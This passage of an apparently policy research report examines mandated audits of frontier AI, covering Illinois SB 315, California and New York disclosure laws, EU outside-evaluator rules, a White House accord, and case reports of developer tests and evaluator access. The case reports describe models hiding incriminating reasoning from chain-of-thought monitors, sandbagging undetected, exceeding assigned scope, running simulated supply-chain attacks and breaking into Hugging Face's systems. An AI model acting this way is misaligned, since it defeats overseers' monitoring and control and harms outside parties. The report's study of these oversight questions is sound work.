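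The Commission can also investigate and fine companies without waiting for an audit. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading verification badges, its advertising database and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation in December 2023, before the first audits were finished, so an audit did not start the case. The fine is evidence that an active regulator can impose consequences, but it doesn't show that the audit contributed to them.

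### No comparison group

None of these studies compares organizations that faced an audit with similar ones that did not, so they can't show whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or had no effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it complied with the law by not using its hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. The law changed how that employer hired, but someone searching its website would find only that an audit was missing. It isn't clear whether applicants benefited, because the people who replaced the software might be more or less biased than it was.

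Comparing audits from different years doesn't reliably show whether a tool has improved. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 audit reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and the reports included few details about which version of a tool the auditor had tested. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have improved the tool, but the applicants or the auditor's choice of data might also have changed. Employers with bad results could also have stopped publishing, which would make the remaining audits look better even if no tool had improved.

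A more convincing study would use hiring records instead of published audits. Researchers could compare the same companies' hiring in New York and in other cities, before and after July 2023, and include companies that never posted an audit. If the hiring gap between groups narrowed in New York but not elsewhere, the law would be a plausible cause.

The European audits are harder to study this way because the act covers every platform above the size threshold. The audits also began at about the same time as the duties they check, and while the Commission was opening investigations. A researcher could compare a platform's service in Europe with its service elsewhere, if the company ran them differently. But even a clear difference would reflect the whole act, and the audit might account for little of it.

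## What frontier AI audit laws and proposals require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. An outside auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, but does not have to test the developer's models. The European Union comes closer to requiring outside tests of models, though developers can sometimes skip them.

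### What an Illinois auditor has to check

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

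From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how the company decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it uses outside experts.

The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

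Also from January 2028, the company must hire an independent auditor every year to check its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the company to follow the framework, review it every year, publish a risk summary when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The company also must not make misleading statements about any of this. The rules on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check compliance with them.

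The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough authority. This assessment resembles the auditor's opinion on controls under Sarbanes-Oxley. But accountants have a written definition of a material weakness, while the Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially" or "material". It told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have these for company accounts, but nobody has yet settled them for AI safety frameworks.

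The act requires auditors to check whether a developer followed its own framework, although DLA Piper (2026) described it as requiring audits of AI "models". Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to have a safety committee review the results before release. The auditor would ask for the test records and the minutes of the committee's meeting. If the developer ran the test and the committee met, the developer has complied. The auditor does not have to find out whether the test questions were too easy or whether the committee made a sensible decision, though a conscientious auditor might raise these points when assessing internal controls.

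Because the developer must carry out its framework as well as publish it, the auditor still has to check whether the developer has kept its promises. This should help against policy-practice decoupling, but much less against means-ends decoupling, because even promises that are kept may achieve little.

The act also gives developers a reason to promise less. They set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the state can penalize them for not following their own frameworks. Promising to "consider" a bad test result therefore carries much less legal risk than promising to hold the model back.

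Developers can also change their frameworks. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that scores above 60 on a danger test, and its new model scores 70. The company could apparently raise the limit to 80 and release the model, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would learn about the change, but possibly only after the release.

### Who hires the auditor, and what the auditor can see

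The company chooses and pays its own auditor. The act forbids either from having a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but they do not stop it from replacing an auditor who writes a critical one. The act sets no limit on how long an auditor may work for the same company. It does not expressly forbid the auditor from selling the company other services, although a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest.

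An auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It isn't clear whether "materials" includes the model itself, though an auditor who wanted to repeat one of the developer's tests could argue that it does.

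The company may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. These restrictions are reasonable for files that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they would make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

The act does not require auditors to be licensed or assign a public body to inspect their work the way the PCAOB inspects auditors of public companies. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list conflicts of interest among the staff. But the act penalizes only developers, so an auditor who certified a careless report would face no penalty under it.

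### After the Illinois audit

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy that it redacts itself. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

The company must also send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, but they too receive a redacted copy, and the act entitles them only to a redacted version if they ask for access. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" these offices from public records requests, so the legislature evidently thought they might obtain one. The attorney general might be able to get the full report during a lawsuit. But the audit clauses do not require the company to hand it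 over, even though it must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

The audit is yearly and isn't tied to a particular release, and the act sets no deadline for finishing it. A company could release a model in February 2028, hire its auditor in November, receive the report the following March and publish it in April 2029, fourteen months after the release. The findings might improve how the company handles its next model but would come too late to affect this one.

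A bad report carries no penalty of its own, and the company does not have to accept the auditor's recommendations. However, the attorney general can sue over some failures that an audit might reveal, including failure to follow the framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is $1 million (0.2 percent of annual revenue) for the first violation and $3 million (0.6 percent) for each later one. Ten violations could cost it $28 million, or 5.6 percent of annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.006 percent. If such a company expected to earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a month early, the penalty alone would not deter it.

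A published report that a developer had broken its safety promises could worry customers and investors. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but it leaves other legal remedies in place, so someone harmed by a model could try to use the report as evidence in an ordinary lawsuit.

A federal law could replace much of this system. The act lets the state designate federal rules that a developer may follow instead, but only if those rules are at least roughly as strict and require independent audits.

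### Disclosure in California and New York

California considered mandatory audits before Illinois did. SB 1047 would have required them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and according to Lawfare the veto shaped its successor, SB 53. That bill, which became law in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarize their assessment of its catastrophic risks. The law firm ZwillGen notes that they must also disclose whether outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can report that.

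*What is California's AI safety law*, by researchers at the Brookings Institution, justifies this choice on the grounds that disclosure can produce the information later AI policy will need. The weakness is that the developer supplies the information. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, because a regulator who reads only a company's own account will usually learn of a failure only if an employee reports it or it causes visible harm.

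New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law after amendments brought the two closer. Neither has an equivalent to the Illinois audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But New York's law creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Such an office could develop the expertise to question a company's reports, which an attorney general with many other duties may lack.

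Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors. Under SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, the attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models and could revoke the designation of any that did the job badly. A developer with a certified model would get a defense against some lawsuits. This would make a failed review expensive for the developer, but it would also encourage developers to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, a more modest bill, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct.

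### Outside testers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer has to evaluate the model, which includes having testers try to make it behave dangerously. The act itself lets the developer do this testing.

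The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, adds a commitment to have qualified independent evaluators test a company's model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the act.

The code lets a company go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the company started looking early, for example with a public call, and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

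Both exceptions are sensible, because few people can do this work and retesting every minor update would waste their time. But the company makes the first judgment about whether two models are similar enough, and it might find no willing evaluators if it offered them too little time or access. The main safeguard is that the company must justify the absence of outside evaluators in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models.

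The Commission has much more power than the Illinois attorney general. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate models directly or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the Illinois maximum for a later violation.

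### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. It describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside "auditor or evaluator" independently checks the same thing, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains.

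Outside reviewers have a more useful question to answer under the accord than under the Illinois law. They are supposed to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A reviewer could do this by trying to get a model to break into a protected computer and checking whether the company's monitoring detected the attempt, or simply by reading the company's records. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't prescribe a testing method or have the government appoint the auditor. The accord also doesn't commit companies to publishing the results.

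Officials and the companies met on December 3 to set dates, which the White House posted on X. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will also aim to meet by then. On this schedule, the companies could hire auditors a month before settling the standards they would apply. This may do no harm if the auditors help write good standards, but it could also let a company choose an auditor who will accept weak ones.

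The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Trump told reporters in September that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). None of the accord's four layers gives one company a right to inspect another, so "policing themselves" would be more accurate. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", according to Joe Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

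### How the requirements compare

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Binding in California, and in New York from January 2027 | Act binding, code voluntary | Voluntary |
| What reviewers examine | Compliance with the framework and related duties, and internal controls | No required outside review; developers disclose their own assessments | The model's systemic risks | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended |
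| When | Yearly, whatever the release dates | Developers disclose at release | Before release, with later updates | No fixed schedule for reviews |
| Who chooses and pays the reviewer | The developer | No required reviewer | The developer normally chooses and arranges payment | The developer |
| What a bad result triggers | Nothing automatic; the attorney general may sue over some violations | The attorney general may sue over some violations | The developer must address unacceptable risks; the Commission can restrict the model or impose fines | The board committee should ensure a fix |
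| Who sees the full report | The developer and auditor; the state receives a redacted copy | No required audit report | The AI Office receives the developer's report, with outside reports where confidentiality allows | The board committee receives the auditor's reports |
| Who checks the reviewer | Nobody named | No required reviewer | No dedicated inspector, but the Commission can run its own tests | Nobody named |

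Every arrangement that uses reviewers lets developers choose them. The arrangements differ more in what reviewers examine and what happens afterward. In Europe, a regulator with the power to act can learn about a problem before the model goes on sale. In Illinois, the public is guaranteed to see some of the auditor's report, but the audit clauses give the state no right to see more. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to directors, who can stop a release, but outsiders may never learn what the directors did with them.

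### Why supporters start with compliance

One reason to audit compliance first is to check whether companies keep the safety promises they have already made. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that transparency alone was not enough, citing tobacco companies that had misled the public despite the evidence available about their products. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as the next step after self-reporting. Auditors can check compliance before anyone agrees on which tests a safe model should pass.

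*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, makes the best case for this approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that a legislature that writes detailed rules now may lock in ineffective ones, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets developers, who have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better rules later.

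Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step. They want California to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also leave open how detailed safety frameworks must be, which is especially important in Illinois, where a vague framework would leave the auditor little to check. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so its sympathy for relying on developers' expertise deserves some scrutiny. But its recommendations would increase outside checking of these companies.

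Supporters also need time to find auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Confirming that a company followed its own procedures takes less specialized skill than designing a test for biological weapons knowledge, so audit firms could probably begin with compliance work and recruit scientists as the market grows. But they might build their businesses around checking documents and then have little reason to learn how to do harder evaluations.

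The evidence dilemma is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, since today's tests may soon be useless. It is a much weaker argument for letting a developer choose its own auditor or withhold parts of the report from the state, because legislators can decide both questions without predicting how AI will develop.

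## Case reports: frontier AI evaluations and release decisions

Frontier developers were testing their models long before Illinois required audits, and they have sometimes changed a release after a bad result. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each case, we ask who ran the test and when, what the result was, what the developer did next, and whether the developer would probably have done the same without the test.

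Almost no law required these tests, so the developers mostly decided what to test. They also choose what to disclose. A company may never tell anyone that it dropped a dangerous model, and it has even more reason to keep quiet about ignoring a bad result. With so few cases, we can see how a test might affect a release but can't estimate how often one does.

### GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this judgment on its own tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did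 not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Further testing confirmed the concern. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 1, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), in which it rated a model Critical for the first time.

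OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

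The rating probably caused some of these restrictions, because OpenAI had first published its framework in 2023, long before it knew how Astra would score, and a company has little commercial reason to interrupt its customers' work. Other events also influenced the restrictions. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of that incident, not because of Astra's test results, and used what it learned to design Astra's safeguards. It had also limited access to advanced cyber functions in February, when it launched an earlier model that it rated one level lower (Fortune, 2026). Without the Critical rating, OpenAI would probably still have restricted Astra, but less tightly, and might have released it sooner.

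A second worrying result had much less effect. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

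OpenAI released Astra anyway and said it would keep investigating. It argued that these findings came largely from tests in which the model was instructed to hide, and that Astra otherwise broke security rules less often than Sol. This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI had a published limit for cyber capability and cited none for this problem, so nothing obliged it to delay the release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI says it will not tolerate a further decline in later models without new ways to verify that they behave as intended.

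### Two tests that ranked the models differently

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before its release. It found that Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task, even when testers had made the limits explicit, and carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. AISI published more detail on September 28. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

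OpenAI's own test had ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

These results can both be correct. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident and had trained Astra with particular attention to respecting security restrictions, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misconduct but not the kind AISI examined. AISI's figures also count only completed attacks, so Sol may have tried more often than 6.3 percent of the time and sometimes failed because it was a weaker hacker. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are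 informative about other settings.

OpenAI knew about AISI's main finding when it released Astra. AISI published the details later, but Futurum Group was already describing the finding in its coverage of the launch. OpenAI could answer that the public gets Astra with the filters on. Still, there is no public sign that the finding changed the release.

### A canceled release

OpenAI planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

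If the report is right, this is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release the model, and a similar problem had already embarrassed it at Hugging Face. That history probably made managers more cautious, so the same test result might not have stopped a release in 2025. The model might also have disappointed OpenAI in ways that the press did not learn about. The public learned of the decision from a newspaper, so other canceled releases may have gone unreported.

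### Anthropic's biological safeguards

Anthropic's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached this point. In one trial, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon as people who had only the internet, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Anthropic released the model with filters that block dangerous answers about such weapons and with stronger protection against theft.

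On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 with ordinary safeguards. That model had done less well in the trial. Both models came from the same company and faced the same competitors and public mood, so the difference in safeguards probably reflects the difference in test results. This comparison covers only two models, but none of the other cases includes a comparison like it.

About a week before the release, Anthropic had also made the stronger standard easier to meet by narrowing its security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The test therefore led to safeguards that were stronger than Sonnet 4's but weaker than those the framework had required a month earlier.

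The framework's higher threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons has left more room for judgment. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Both statements could be true, because a model might greatly help an expert team without enabling it to create a novel weapon. But outsiders have little way to check this judgment, because it depends on confidential tests and the developer's reading of its own rule.

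### When the developer changes or interprets the rule

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that if one company pauses alone, a less careful one could take the lead, leaving the world no safer. This may be right, but when the race is close, Anthropic may no longer have to stop after a test result that would once have required it to. That is also when a company is most tempted to take risks. We don't know whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise, because no published result ever required it to stop.

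The same rewrite introduced regular risk reports, which outsiders have criticized in public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a section of the February report on the risk of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, for example, that a staff survey the report relied on had too few respondents and badly framed questions. This criticism is a good sign of METR's independence. But METR published its review in May, about three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered. By then Anthropic had built a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report nor the review applied to it.

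OpenAI and the Midas Project, a group that tracks developers' safety promises, disagreed over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model launched in February 2026. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was treating the model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that a High rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had violated California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their frameworks.

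According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, so outsiders first saw it when the decision it justified was already public.

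The allegation remains unproven. If OpenAI's reading was sincere, it followed a poorly drafted framework. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI complied in name but skipped part of what the rule required. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that such commitments tend to give way when they conflict with a launch. The group campaigns on this issue and looks for violations, so its list of cases is a poor guide to how often developers keep their promises.

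The question returned after the Hugging Face incident, when some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, according to another Fortune article (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, so the case may not settle what the framework required in February. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

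### An unclear result and a useful one

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on June 26, 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. One of METR's main measures is the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. METR warned that its figures for Sol were not robust. Even a developer that bore all the harm could have learned little from them about whether to release the model, unlike in the earlier invented example, where the test was accurate. METR deserves credit for the warning, since a confident number would have helped OpenAI market the model more than it helped OpenAI decide whether to release it.

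Government testers had a more practical effect in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and attacked the released product in July. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Its experts combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

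OpenAI says the collaboration led to fixes. It probably would not have made them so soon without CAISI, because it had not found the flaws itself. But repairing a flaw costs much less than delaying a launch, and OpenAI had strong reasons to repair these flaws once it knew about them.

The table compares the main cases. Its last column is a judgment.

| Case | Who tested, and when | What the developer did | Likely outcome without the test |
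|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber rating | OpenAI, before release | Delayed some work and restricted cyber functions | Looser restrictions, perhaps sooner |
| GPT-6 Astra, out-of-scope attacks | AISI, before release | Released it with filters on | Much the same |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, before planned release | Shelved the release | Release in October |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, before release | Added stronger safeguards | Weaker safeguards |
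| Claude Opus 4.6, risk report | METR's review, after release | Had already released it | Much the same |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, before release | Added cyber safeguards but disputed the need for others | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, before release | Released it | Much the same |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI, before and after release | Fixed security flaws | Flaws open for longer |

The three tests that most affected a release were all the developer's own. This may be because developers see their models first and can test them for months, while outsiders usually start late. It may also be because developers prefer to publicize decisions they can take credit for.

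### What outside evaluators get to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how outside evaluators were working at the end of 2025. Most had only "black-box" access, so they could send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few could read the model's chain of thought or use a version trained not to refuse requests. Evaluators rarely if ever saw the training data or the model's internal workings.

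Evaluators who got a model before release rarely had it for more than a few weeks. They lost some of that time to practical problems, such as strict limits on the number of questions, or a company changing the model halfway through and making the earlier results useless. Companies also often declined to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions. If a company does train on them, its next model may pass the same test because it has already seen the questions.

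Each evaluator usually negotiated its own confidential contract, and developers could influence when it tested, what it tested and what it published. Some developers did not name their evaluators. The survey relies partly on its writers' own experience, and many of them work for organizations that test AI models or want more auditing. They know these arrangements well but have an interest in calling for better access.

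The terms affect decisions as well as findings. An evaluator who gets a model two weeks before launch has little time to find a serious problem, and the developer has even less to fix it. An evaluator who complains publicly about this may not get the next model. METR avoids one source of pressure by refusing payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it still accepts free access and computing credits from developers.

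Evaluators' access improved in some respects during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. METR could also state whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. In separate projects, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

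Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries during tests by two outside partners. An evaluator given a powerful model with its safeguards switched off also needs good security. But a developer can give the same reasons to keep an evaluator away from something embarrassing, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive is the real one.

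### The pledge to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and question the people building it, long before an approaching launch makes changes difficult.

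Anthropic has gone further toward keeping the promise. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters article, reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

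Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The team does not share what it learns with other METR researchers, including those working with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic says it withholds its models' design because evaluators may also work with its competitors.

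Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report but needs the company's approval to publish. The review could test the kind of judgment Anthropic made about Mythos 5, but the public might never see unfavorable findings.

Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might do excellent work, but a dispute with Anthropic could hurt their joint business as well as put its evaluation fee at risk.

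In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear being fired will be less willing to tell evaluators about problems.

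On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |
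| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful projects, and some of the terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But the projects fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo and Transluce may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the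 article describes come from the announcements. All three dismissed employees also regard the agreements as a retreat from the promise.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about that question, and an Illinois auditor will have to answer it from 2028. The projects are also too new to have produced evidence about decisions. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

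## How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

No auditor has yet completed an audit under the Illinois law, so predictions about such audits have to rest on older reviews. The argument for expecting ritual goes like this:

1. A mandated review tends to become a ritual when the organization picks and pays its reviewer, the reviewer checks procedure instead of results, the review follows the real commitment, bad findings trigger nothing, and nobody re-tests the reviewer's work.
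2. The rules for frontier AI have most of these features.
3. Evaluating frontier AI resembles the older reviews in the respects that matter.

If all three claims are true, mandated reviews of frontier AI will tend to become rituals too.

### The evidence for each condition

No study has varied all five conditions, so the evidence for each comes from a different place. The grades below are judgments.

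| Condition | Best evidence | Strength | Illinois law | European rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organization picks and pays the reviewer | Randomized experiment in Gujarat | Strong for false reports, weak for ritual | Yes | Usually |
| The reviewer checks procedure, not results | Close reading of DNA software tests and hiring audits | Moderate | Mostly | No |
| The review follows the real commitment | Surveys and document comparisons of environmental assessments | Moderate | Often | Partly |
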